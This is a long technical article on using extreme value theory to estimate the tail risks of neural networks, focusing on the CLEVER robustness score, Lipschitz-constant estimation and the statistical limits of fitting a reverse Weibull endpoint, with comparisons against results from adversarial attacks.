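# Extreme value theory for estimating the tail behavior and worst-case margins of neural networks

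## What does extreme value theory say, and why apply it to neural networks?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates from them to values larger than any observed. Mathematicians worked out its central theorem between the 1920s and the 1940s. Civil engineers began using it in the 1950s, because a dam or a sea wall may have to withstand forces greater than any on record. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the standard example of a sea wall that must hold for a hundred years when the local record of sea levels covers only ten.

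Researchers now apply the same mathematics to neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers fitted to data. Here the claims usually extend much further beyond the observations. A tester can run a few thousand inputs through a network, but the claim may cover every input in a region around a photograph, or the billions of queries that users will send to a language model (a network that writes text) after its release. Suppose that one query in a million draws a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the problem about 999 times out of 1,000, while a billion user queries will draw about a thousand dangerous answers.

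A good average test result is compatible with almost any frequency of rare disasters. Nearly every benchmark of language-model safety or quality nonetheless reports an average, as Zhou (2026) observes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. A tester can also look for a pattern among the worst results. If the worst, the tenth worst and the hundredth worst lie on a regular curve, the tester can try to extend it. Extreme value theory supplies the candidate curves and the conditions under which they apply.

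### The limit theorem

If n independent random quantities have the same distribution function F, where F(z) is the probability that any one of them is at most z, then the largest, Mₙ, is at most z with probability F(z)ⁿ, because all n must be at most z. This formula is enough if F is known, but in practice F must be estimated, and raising it to the n-th power magnifies small errors. For example, the largest of 10,000 draws is at most z with probability 0.37 if F(z) is 0.9999, but 0.14 if F(z) is 0.9998. A sample of 10,000 can't reliably distinguish these two cases, because it would contain about one value above z in the first and about two in the second.

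The alternative is to ask what shape F(z)ⁿ takes when n is large, whatever F may be. Some care is necessary, because for any z below the right endpoint (the largest value the quantity can take, if there is one) F(z)ⁿ simply goes to zero. So one shifts and rescales the maximum, and studies (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ for suitable constants bₙ and aₙ > 0. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem then runs as follows. If some choice of constants makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum converge to a non-degenerate limit G, then, apart from a further shift and change of scale,

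G(z) = exp{−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)}, wherever 1 + ξz > 0,

for some real number ξ, the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula stands for its limit, exp(−e^(−z)). The word "non-degenerate" excludes limits that put all the probability on one point. De Haan (2012), in *Introduction to Extreme Value Theory*, states the condition as a requirement that G take at least three values, since the distribution function of a single point takes only two, 0 and 1.

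The sign of ξ separates three laws, and simple samples show how differently they behave.

At ξ = 0 the limit is the Gumbel law. Exponential draws, which exceed x with probability e^(−x), are the easiest example. With aₙ = 1 and bₙ = log n, the rescaled maximum is at most z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which converges to exp(−e^(−z)). The typical maximum therefore grows like log n, so making the sample ten times as large adds about 2.3 to it, whatever the original sample size.

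A negative ξ gives the reverse Weibull law, the limit for tails that end at a finite value in a regular way. For uniform draws between 0 and 1, the gap between the largest of n draws and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Setting bₙ = 1 and aₙ = 1/n gives (1 + z/n)ⁿ, which converges to e^z for negative z. This is the case ξ = −1.

A positive ξ gives the Fréchet law. If a quantity exceeds x with probability 1/x, for x above 1, then setting aₙ = n and bₙ = 0 gives the limit exp(−1/z), with ξ = 1. In this case, a sample ten times as large has a typical maximum ten times as large.

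Only three limit laws are possible because the limit must satisfy a consistency requirement. The largest of nk draws is also the largest of k maxima, each over n draws. When n is large, both descriptions must lead to the same law, so raising G to the k-th power may shift or stretch it but cannot change its form. The Gumbel law meets this requirement with a shift of log k. It is harder to show that no law outside the three does, and Coles states this result without the proof, which needs functional analysis.

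The domain of attraction of a limit law is the set of distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to it. De Haan lists the normal, exponential, gamma and lognormal distributions in the Gumbel domain, Student's t and the Pareto in the Fréchet domain, and the uniform and beta in the reverse Weibull domain. The theorem applies only when a limit exists. Some distributions, such as the Poisson and geometric, belong to no domain because no rescaling of their maxima produces a limit.

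### Excesses over a threshold

The theorem suggests cutting the data into blocks, keeping the maximum of each block and fitting G to those maxima. Coles considers this wasteful, because one block may hold several extreme events and the fit ignores all but the largest. The usual alternative, peaks over threshold, keeps every observation above some high level u and models the amount y by which it exceeds u. If maxima of the quantity X converge to an extreme value distribution with tail index ξ, then for a high enough threshold

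P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0,

with e^(−y/σ) as the case ξ = 0. This is the survival function (the probability of exceeding a given value) of the generalized Pareto distribution. Its ξ is the same number as in the law for maxima, and σ is a scale that may depend on u. When ξ is negative, no excess can pass σ/|ξ|, so the fit implies a right endpoint at u + σ/|ξ|. The threshold itself is a compromise. A low one admits ordinary observations to which the approximation does not apply, and a high one leaves too few excesses to fit.

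Extrapolation is now a matter of inverting the formula. Let ζ be the fraction of observations above u. The level that one observation in m exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1], or u + σ log(mζ) when ξ = 0.

Suppose that 1% of observations lie above the threshold and that σ = 1. The heights of three levels above the threshold are then:

| Level exceeded by | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
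| one observation in a thousand | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| one observation in a million | 4.2 | 9.2 | 26.5 |
| one observation in a billion | 4.8 | 16.1 | 120.6 |

The three curves are fairly close together in the range that a test of 10,000 observations can reach, but at a probability of one in a million they differ by a factor of six. For ξ = −0.2 the levels approach an upper limit of 5, while for ξ = 0.2 they keep growing as a power of the sample size.

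A test of that size is too small to distinguish the columns reliably. For a fit to k excesses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, a classical result that Zhou uses to calculate sample sizes. A test of 10,000 observations leaves 100 excesses and a standard error of about 0.1, so a 95% interval around zero runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and covers every column in the table. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 150,000 observations, and even then the one-in-a-million level could lie anywhere from 7.4 to 11.7. These figures hold σ fixed. In a real fit, an estimate of ξ that is too high tends to come with an estimate of σ that is too low, which offsets only part of the error.

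Real data behave much like this. Coles fits 48 years of daily rainfall, in which 152 of 17,531 days exceed a threshold of 30 mm. The estimate of ξ is 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.42. The estimated hundred-year level is 106 mm, with an interval from 82 to 186 mm. A hundred years is only about twice the length of the record, whereas forecasting from a thousand test queries to a million queries in use means extrapolating to a thousand times the size of the sample.

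### Three ways to misread a tail

A negative tail index ξ implies that a quantity has a finite right endpoint, and a positive one implies that it has none. When ξ is zero, which is the Gumbel domain, de Haan notes that both are possible. *Estimation of the Finite Right Endpoint in the Gumbel Domain* gives several examples of bounded distributions in this domain, including the one on [0, 1) with survival function exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)). If we measure excesses over a threshold t close to 1 in units of (1 − t)², the chance that an excess is larger than y units is exp(−y/(1 − y(1 − t))). This tends to e^(−y) as t approaches 1, so the distribution has the exponential tail of the Gumbel domain even though its values are always below 1.

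There is so little probability near such a ceiling that samples rarely come close to it. One draw in 10,000 exceeds 0.902, one in a million exceeds 0.933, and one in a billion exceeds 0.954. By comparison, the largest of 10,000 uniform draws typically comes within about one ten-thousandth of its ceiling. Knowing that the target is finite is therefore not enough to justify a method that assumes the reverse Weibull law.

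The opposite mistake, inferring a limit where none exists, is also possible. The normal distribution has no upper limit, but its maxima approach the Gumbel law so slowly that for samples of 10,000 the best-fitting extreme value distribution has a tail index near −0.07. A negative tail index implies a finite upper limit.

A different problem arises when a quantity has positive probability p of exactly equaling its maximum. The largest of n draws then equals that maximum unless all n fall short, which happens with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The theorem does not apply even after rescaling, because F(z)ⁿ is either 1 or at most (1 − p)ⁿ at every point. The limit can therefore only take the values 0 and 1, which violates de Haan's condition. This hardly matters to someone who wants the maximum if p is one in a hundred, because a sample of a thousand will almost certainly contain it, but when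 p is one in a billion, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss the maximum and contain no sign that it exists.

Fitting software will still return a tail index for such data. Zhou argues that as the threshold nears such a maximum, the usual estimates of ξ tend toward −1, the value for a uniform distribution, regardless of the rest of the data. The same distortion appears when values cluster very close to the maximum without equaling it, as when automatic classifiers score the toxicity of text between 0 and 1 and give clearly toxic passages scores very near 1.

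Everything above depends on n being large, and the theorem does not specify how large. Suppose a quantity is exponential with scale 1, except that one draw in a billion comes from an exponential distribution with scale 100. A sample of a million will almost certainly contain none of the exceptional draws and will fit the case ξ = 0, σ = 1 very well. From that fit, the level exceeded once in ten billion draws is 23, but the true level is 230. The theorem still holds, but its limit describes samples far larger than this one. Coles concedes that extrapolation assumes a mechanism regular enough to continue in the same way beyond the data. He responds that the applications require extrapolation anyway and that no more credible method has appeared. That is a fair reason for an engineer who has to choose some height for a wall to use the method, but a weaker reason to believe a particular number,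 especially for a network, where the regularity of the mechanism is often in doubt.

### A ceiling or a rare level

Applications to networks have two different targets, and it matters which of them a fit is supposed to deliver.

One comes from the study of classifiers, networks that assign an input such as an image to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier chooses a different class. A norm measures the size of the alteration. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the individual pixels, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The gradient of a score lists its rates of change with respect to each pixel, and the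 norm of the gradient gives the steepest slope at that input.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. The answer cannot change until the winning score's lead over some rival falls to zero, and the steepest slope of that lead in the surrounding region limits how soon this can happen. Because the steepest slope is a maximum over infinitely many points, they estimate it from a random sample. They compute gradients at randomly chosen points, fit a reverse Weibull distribution, and use its right endpoint as the estimate of the maximum. This is the central step in computing their CLEVER score.

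The other target is a far quantile, such as the level that one query in a million will exceed. The tester scores each query to a language model by how readily the model produces some unwanted behavior, then asks how high the worst of many queries will score. The worst score among a million queries exceeds the one-in-a-million level about 63% of the time, so the worst score and the quantile are closely related. The Gumbel-tail method estimates far quantiles by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the survival function at the top scores and extending it.

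An endpoint is harder to estimate than a high quantile. In the worked example, moving ξ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the one-in-a-million quantile from 4.2 to 6.0 but doubles the endpoint from 5 to 10. As ξ approaches zero, the fitted endpoint goes to infinity while the quantile stays finite. An endpoint is also harder to check. Anyone with enough computing power can test the quantile by running the million queries and comparing the results with the forecast. A single larger value would refute an estimated endpoint, but no amount of random sampling can confirm it.

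Whether to estimate the endpoint or a quantile depends on who picks the inputs. Someone looking for an adversarial example does not draw points at random, and will use a steep direction even if a million random points missed it. A guarantee against such a person has to cover the endpoint, and an estimate of the steepest slope that is too low makes the network look safer than it is. Ordinary users are more like a random sample, so a quantile is a sensible target for them if the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. Coles makes a similar point about the thousand-year sea level, which is meaningful only if the conditions behind the record persist. This condition can fail for a language model, because its users can change their habits within weeks and some of them deliberately look for bad answers.

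## How does the CLEVER score turn sampled gradients into a robustness margin?

The CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is computed for one input at a time. It is meant to estimate the input's robustness margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the margin, because the margin can be no larger than the perturbation that worked. Weng and colleagues wanted a lower limit, a distance within which no attack can succeed.

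### The margin theorem

Let x₀ be the input, c the class the network predicts for it, and j a rival class. The logit gap g(x) is the raw score for c minus that for j at x. The gap is positive at x₀, and the prediction cannot change from c to j until the gap falls to zero.

Now take a ball of radius R around x₀, that is, all the inputs x₀ + δ whose perturbation δ has size ‖δ‖ at most R. The local Lipschitz constant L is the steepest rate at which g changes within this ball. Formally, it is the smallest number for which |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every two points x and y in the ball. Putting x = x₀ + δ and y = x₀ gives

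g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L. This proves that no perturbation smaller than min(g(x₀)/L, R) can change the prediction to class j. The cap at R is needed because L bounds the slopes only inside the ball. The margin against all other classes is the smallest value this calculation gives for any of them.

If the gap is 2 and the constant L is 4 on a ball of radius R = 5, the guaranteed margin is 0.5. The true margin may be much larger, since the bound is exact only if the gap falls at the maximum rate all the way from its value at x₀ to zero. L never decreases as R grows, because a larger ball includes every slope in the smaller one. If the steepest slope within 0.6 of the same input is 3.5, using that smaller radius raises the guaranteed margin to min(2/3.5, 0.6), or about 0.57.

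The word "cross" in the name refers to the difference between two scores. If both scores rise by 10 for every unit of movement in some direction, the difference does not change, but bounding each score separately would mean allowing for a slope of 20. Hein and Andriushchenko proved the bound for differentiable classifiers in 2017 and gave a formula for L that covered networks with one hidden layer. Weng and colleagues later shortened the proof and extended it to a common kind of network that is not differentiable everywhere.

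### Dual norms and ReLU networks

For a smooth function, L is the largest norm of the gradient in the ball. Which norm to use depends on how one measures the perturbation. The p-norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is the Euclidean norm at p = 2 and tends to the maximum norm as p goes to infinity. Hölder's inequality limits the effect of a small step:

|∇g · δ| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

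The p-norm and q-norm are dual. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values.

For a two-pixel input where the gradient of g is (3, −4), a step of Euclidean length 0.1 can change g by at most 0.5, because the gradient's Euclidean norm is 5. If each pixel can move by up to 0.1, the maximum change is 0.7, because the gradient's 1-norm is 7. If the two movements can total only 0.1, the maximum change is 0.4, which an attacker achieves by changing only the second pixel.

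These limits hold for small steps. For a larger perturbation δ, the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ lies inside the ball. Along this line, g changes at a rate no greater than the largest gradient norm in the ball, so its total change is at most that norm times ‖δ‖.

Many image classifiers use a ReLU, the function max(0, u), which has no gradient at zero because its graph has a corner there. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line crosses only finitely many corners. Weng and colleagues apply the argument to each stretch between corners and add up the changes. The theorem still holds, with one-sided slopes in place of the gradient. The sampling procedure doesn't change, since a random point almost never lands exactly on a corner.

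The linear pieces complicate the statistics. The same authors show that in a network with one hidden layer of U ReLU units and d inputs, the gradient norm takes at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) different values, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. With three units and two inputs, there are at most seven. Each value has a probability equal to its share of the ball's volume, so the largest value has a positive probability, and the limit theorem for maxima does not strictly apply. A large network has so many small pieces that the sampled norms can look continuous, and the CLEVER calculation treats them as continuous.

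### Why the steepest slope is hard to find

The gap g(x₀) is easy to read off the network's output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, finds the gradient at any single point in one backward pass. The difficulty is the number of points. An image has 784 input values in MNIST (handwritten digits), 3,072 in CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), and 150,528 in the version of ImageNet that large classifiers use. Even a grid with two settings per pixel would have about 10²³⁶ points for an MNIST digit.

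The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Even approximating the constant is intractable under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

Rigorous methods usually compute an upper bound on L. Dividing by this bound instead of L gives a smaller but still valid margin. The simplest method finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then multiplies these factors. The product can be much larger than L, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues report that if these directions were independent and random, one could divide the product by about π for each pair of neighboring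 layers. For seven layers, that would reduce the bound by a factor of about 960, but the directions in real networks are not independent.

Sharper bounds on the Lipschitz constant take more computation. Fast-Lip determines which ReLU units can switch on or off inside the ball and uses this to bound each coordinate of the gradient. LipSDP computes a bound by convex optimization over matrices, and LipMIP finds the exact constant of a ReLU network for some norms by integer programming. Weng and colleagues considered the exact verification methods available at the time practical only for very small networks, so they used sampling to score classifiers built for ImageNet.

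### Slopes between pairs of points

The idea of estimating a Lipschitz constant from extremes came from global optimization, the search for the lowest point of a function. If the constant is known, an algorithm can rule out whole regions. For example, if f(x) = 10 and L = 4, no point within a distance of 1 of x can have a value below 6. The constant is usually unknown, but Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Topics in Lipschitz global optimisation* (1995), and then Wood and Zhang's *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (1996) proposed a statistical way to estimate it.

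The method draws n random pairs of points, computes the slope |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖ for each pair, and keeps the largest. It repeats this m times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the m largest slopes. The right endpoint of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L. Engineers still use this method, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes it as a way to obtain the constant that a learning controller needs.

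The function f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why estimating the maximum slope from random samples can work. The slope between x and y is x + y, which never exceeds 2. A random pair has a slope within t of 2 with probability t²/2, so the largest of 100 slopes is typically about 0.12 too low. This largest slope follows a reverse Weibull distribution with tail index −1/2, and fitting that distribution to many such maxima can correct for most of the error.

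In high dimensions, the slope between two random points is a poor estimate of the steepest slope. Consider a linear function of 3,072 variables whose gradient has Euclidean norm L everywhere. The slope between two points is L times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. For a random line, the cosine is typically about 1/√3072, or 1/55, and even the largest slope among half a million random pairs will usually be less than a tenth of L. The reverse Weibull law still holds in principle, but its tail index is about −0.0007, so close to zero that no realistic fit could locate the endpoint. By contrast, the norm of the gradient at any one point is exactly L.

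*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that for some functions, the number of evaluations needed to estimate the Lipschitz constant from slopes grows exponentially with the dimension. Weng and colleagues describe Wood and Zhang's method as one for functions of a single variable, although Zhang also studied functions of several variables. When they tried it on classifiers, the slopes were far too small, which made the margins far too large. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen rival classes, the average Euclidean margin from pairwise slopes was 2.50, even though an attack had changed the network's answers with perturbations that averaged 0.37. The average CLEVER score was 0.15.

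### The CLEVER algorithm

Weng and colleagues instead sampled gradient norms directly. For an input x₀, a rival class j and a choice of norm, their procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the logit gap g(x₀).
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around x₀. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, take its q-norm, and keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
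3. Repeat the second step until there are 500 batches. This takes 512,000 gradients and leaves 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the parameters under which the observed values have the highest probability density.
5. Use the fitted endpoint â in place of L. The score for class j is min(g(x₀)/â, R).
6. If the question is whether any wrong answer is possible, run the first five steps for every rival class and take the smallest score.

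In the fourth step, the distribution function is G(y) = exp{−((a − y)/b)^c} for y below a, and 1 for y at or above a. Here a is the endpoint, b sets the scale, and c describes how quickly values thin out near the endpoint. This is the reverse Weibull law from the limit theorem, written with different symbols, and its tail index is ξ = −1/c.

Fitting a distribution can only lower the score relative to using the largest sampled gradient norm, because the fitted endpoint must lie above every observed value. Otherwise the fitted distribution would give some of the data zero probability. If the largest of the 512,000 sampled norms is 3.8 and the fitted endpoint is 4, extreme value theory contributes only that increase of 0.2, which lowers the score for a gap of 2 from 0.53 (2/3.8) to 0.50 (2/4).

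One batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, three ImageNet classifiers, on a single graphics card of the time. At that rate, 500 batches take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes for one image and one rival class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so following the last step literally and covering every rival would take about a month for a single image on ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues ran that step only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. For ImageNet, they scored each image against the runner-up, the least likely class and a random class.

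They also found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, which cuts the computation by a factor of five to ten. The main exception was an MNIST network with a modified ReLU, where the score kept changing as they added batches. They advise starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score settles. Once it settles, more draws from the same ball would not change the fit much, but the fitted value could still be wrong.

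This is a real possibility because, in high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image and a Euclidean ball of radius 5, the chance that a uniformly drawn point lies within 4.9 of the center is (4.9/5)³⁰⁷², about one in 10²⁷. The average Euclidean scores reported for CIFAR-10 are all below 1, so the procedure draws conclusions about a small neighborhood of the image from gradients at a distance of almost exactly 5. A steep patch close to the image would count toward the true L, but the sample would almost certainly include no points from it. A smaller R would bring the sampled points closer to the image without weakening the guarantee, as long as R stayed above the resulting score.

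### A theorem about L and an estimate of L

If L is known, no attack smaller than the margin min(g(x₀)/L, R) can succeed. The CLEVER score uses the estimate â in place of L, so it loses this guarantee. Suppose the true constant in the earlier example is 5 and the fit gives 4. The score is then 0.5, but the theorem guarantees only 0.4, and an attack of size 0.45 may succeed. Weng and colleagues accurately call the score an estimate of a lower bound. They also list "strong theoretical guarantees" among its advantages, but those guarantees apply only to the bound computed with the true L.

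Sampling tends to underestimate L, and so overstate the margin g(x₀)/L, because no sampled gradient can be steeper than the true maximum. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that, for functions in general, data can support a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper one, unless one has sampled every possible input. Because L is in the denominator, a lower bound on L gives an upper bound on the margin, whereas a robustness guarantee needs a lower bound on the margin.

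Multiplying the steepest observed slope by a safety factor does not solve the problem, and *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) rejects such estimates as provably unreliable. They can fail because two functions can agree at every sampled point while one of them has a narrow, very steep patch between samples, and no factor fixed in advance is large enough for every such patch.

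An extreme value fit bases its correction on the data, which is more sensible than using a fixed factor, but it depends on slopes becoming rarer near their maximum in the way the reverse Weibull law describes. The estimate also has sampling error. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020), which applies the pairwise method to models of robot motion, also computes a standard error for the fitted endpoint, whereas the CLEVER score uses only the endpoint.

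### The second-order score

The original score assumes that the gap might fall at its steepest rate from the start, even though the gradient at x₀ is known exactly. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this known gradient. Its version of the score requires a twice-differentiable function, so it works for networks with smooth activations such as tanh but not for ReLU networks.

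Write γ for the gap at x₀ and b for the q-norm of the gradient there. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. Taylor's theorem gives, for some point x₀ + sδ on the line between x₀ and x₀ + δ,

g(x₀ + δ) = γ + ∇g(x₀) · δ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ.

The second term is at least −b‖δ‖. If a is the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball, the third is at least −½a‖δ‖². The gap therefore stays non-negative as long as

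γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖² ≥ 0.

Solving the quadratic gives the guaranteed margin

min( (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, R ).

As a approaches zero the first expression tends to γ/b, the correct distance for a linear function.

The gradient at x₀ needs no estimate, but a is again a maximum over infinitely many points, so it is estimated as before, with Hessian norms in place of gradient norms. The second-order score therefore also depends on a fitted endpoint. The method is restricted to the Euclidean case, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Power iteration finds this factor by repeatedly applying the matrix to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The second-order score takes more computation for each sampled point than the first-order score.

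Neither formula is always better. With γ = 2 and L = 4 as before, and b = 2, the first-order margin is 0.50, while the second-order margin is 0.62 if a = 4 and 0.43 if a = 12. The second-order margin is larger exactly when γ < 2L(L − b)/a, so the second-order formula does better when the gap is small, the gradient at the input is small compared with those nearby, and the curvature is low.

Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10 that classified 72.6% of the validation images correctly. They used 100 batches of 200 points for both.

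| Rival class | Average first-order score | Average second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |

The runner-up class has the smallest gap by definition, so the second-order score's advantage there fits the formula. But the gap cannot fully explain the results, because the least likely class has the largest gap and the second-order score still does better on it than on random classes.

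The paper concludes from the averages that the two scores agree, but on individual images the higher score exceeded the lower by 44% to 77% on average, depending on the rival class and on which score was higher. Two valid lower bounds can differ by that much, and if L and a were known, one could report the larger. This is riskier with estimates, because underestimating L or a raises the corresponding score, so choosing the larger score tends to favor the fit with the underestimate.

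## Is the fitted endpoint really the steepest slope?

Nobody can compute the true local Lipschitz constant L of a large network, so Weng and colleagues had to check their estimate indirectly, by comparing the scores with attack results and testing whether the sampled maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. Later researchers found ways to compute L exactly for small networks, so there it can be compared directly with the fitted endpoint â.

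### Scores and successful attacks

A successful attack of size β sets an upper limit on the robustness margin, so a CLEVER score s above β is an error whose minimum size we can calculate. By the margin theorem, g(x₀)/L ≤ β for any successful attack inside the ball. Since s = g(x₀)/â, the true L must be at least s/β times â. For example, if the score is 0.6 and an attack of size 0.3 succeeds, the steepest slope is at least twice the fitted endpoint.

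Weng and colleagues attacked 11 networks: four that classify MNIST digits, four that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the three ImageNet classifiers. Each group of four has a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer network, and two versions of the seven-layer network with a defense against attacks. One version uses defensive distillation, which retrains the network on output probabilities from an earlier copy. The other uses a bounded ReLU, which replaces max(0, u) with a function that stops rising at a fixed height. They took 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network, left out those that the network misclassified, and aimed the attacks at three rival classes: the runner-up, a random class and the least likely class.

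They used two attacks, both of which succeeded on every image. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradient descent to keep the perturbation small while a penalty term pushes the network toward the rival class, and it is strong in the Euclidean norm. I-FGSM (the iterative fast gradient sign method) suits the maximum norm. It takes many small steps, and each step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's gradient.

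This gives 33 combinations of network and rival class. In 28 of them, the average Euclidean score was below the average size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations. The table lists the other five, along with the averages from Wood and Zhang's pairwise slopes.

| Network and rival class | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER score | Score from pairwise slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU, least likely | 2.35 | 3.31 | 52.06 |
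| MNIST, bounded ReLU, random | 1.92 | 2.57 | 37.53 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU, runner-up | 1.40 | 1.58 | 23.55 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, runner-up | 1.13 | 1.38 | 7.85 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up | 0.26 | 0.60 | 4.95 |

In the last row, the ratio of the averages is 2.3, so for at least one image the true L was more than twice the fitted endpoint. The pairwise slopes did far worse, with an average score larger than the average attack in all 24 combinations for MNIST and CIFAR-10, by factors of 2.3 to 22 in the Euclidean norm.

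For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues also counted the images whose score exceeded the size of a successful attack. With Inception-v3 and the Carlini–Wagner attack in the Euclidean norm, this happened for 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% for a random class and 15% for the runner-up. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the figure was never above 4%. They note that most of the excesses on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

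In the maximum norm, no ImageNet score exceeded the size of the smallest perturbation the attacks found, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. These perturbations were, on average, roughly three to ten times as large as the scores. Even the correct value of g(x₀)/L may be far below the true margin, so an estimate of L that is three times too low can triple the score without pushing it above the smallest perturbation found.

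The version of the score that covers all rival classes did better, with an average below the average attack for all eight small networks in both norms. Because it takes the smallest of nine scores, it tends to select the rival class whose fitted endpoint is highest relative to the gap, which offsets some of the underestimation.

The score can also be misleading when used to compare networks, as the bounded ReLU shows. On MNIST, this activation raised the average Euclidean score for the least likely class from 1.26 to 3.31. The increase was interpreted as a sign that the network had become more resilient, but the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a slightly smaller perturbation than before, 2.35 instead of 2.38. In the maximum norm, the score nearly tripled while the smallest perturbation found by an attack fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

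### A lenient test of fit

The second check was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance D between the fitted distribution function and the observed one (the fraction of the 500 maxima at or below each value). If someone chose the right curve before seeing the data, D would exceed about 0.061 in only 5% of samples of this size. Weng and colleagues accepted a fit unless the test rejected it at this 5% level. Between 93.3% and 100% of images passed, depending on the network, the rival class and the norm.

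These rates are suspiciously good. A properly calibrated test rejects one correct fit in twenty, but in 40 of the 66 combinations it rejected none. The likely reason is that maximum likelihood had already fitted the curve's three parameters to the same 500 maxima, which makes D smaller. This effect is well known for the normal distribution, where the correct 5% threshold for 500 values is about 0.040 when the mean and variance are estimated from the data. The paper mentions no such correction.

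Even with a correction, the test would not check the endpoint, because D depends on how well the curve matches the sample maxima, and the endpoint lies beyond all of them. Take two reverse Weibull distributions with location 3 and scale 0.1, one with tail index −0.1 and the other with −0.05. Their endpoints are 3 + 0.1/0.1 = 4 and 3 + 0.1/0.05 = 5, so a logit gap of 2 gives scores of 0.5 and 0.4. But the two distribution functions never differ by more than 0.013, far below either threshold, so a test on 500 values will usually accept both.

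In the paper's own results for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class, every image passed the test, although the average score was more than twice the average size of a successful attack. A good fit to the sampled maxima is therefore not evidence that the endpoint is right.

### Smooth peaks and flat pieces

Weng and colleagues justify the reverse Weibull law by noting that the gradient norms are bounded. That isn't enough, because bounded quantities can also belong to the Gumbel domain or to no domain. There is a better argument for smooth networks, but its result is discouraging.

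Suppose the gradient norm has a single highest point inside the ball and falls off quadratically in all d directions. The points where the norm is within t of L then form an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), and so is the probability that a random point lands in it. Because this probability is a power of t, the reverse Weibull law holds, with tail index ξ = −2/d.

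For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the tail index is about −0.00065, as close to zero as it was for pairwise slopes. The endpoint of such a distribution is 1,536 scale units above its location, while 500 draws from it spread over about eight. Sampling ten times as many gradients would close only 0.15% of the distance between the largest sampled norm and L. The endpoint would be easier to estimate if the gradient norm varied along only a few directions. With 20 directions, the tail index would be −0.1. Trained networks may be closer to this second case, but the limit theorem doesn't guarantee this.

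The gradient norm of a ReLU network takes finitely many values, so it has no smooth peaks and the limit theorem does not strictly apply. For networks with one hidden layer, the CLEVER paper proves that the norm's distribution function is piecewise constant, with a final jump equal to the share p of the ball's volume where the slope is steepest. The same reasoning covers deeper ReLU networks, which also have finitely many linear pieces. The theorem as printed mistakenly calls the function piecewise linear. In that case the norm would behave like a uniform variable near its maximum, and the reverse Weibull law would hold with ξ = −1.

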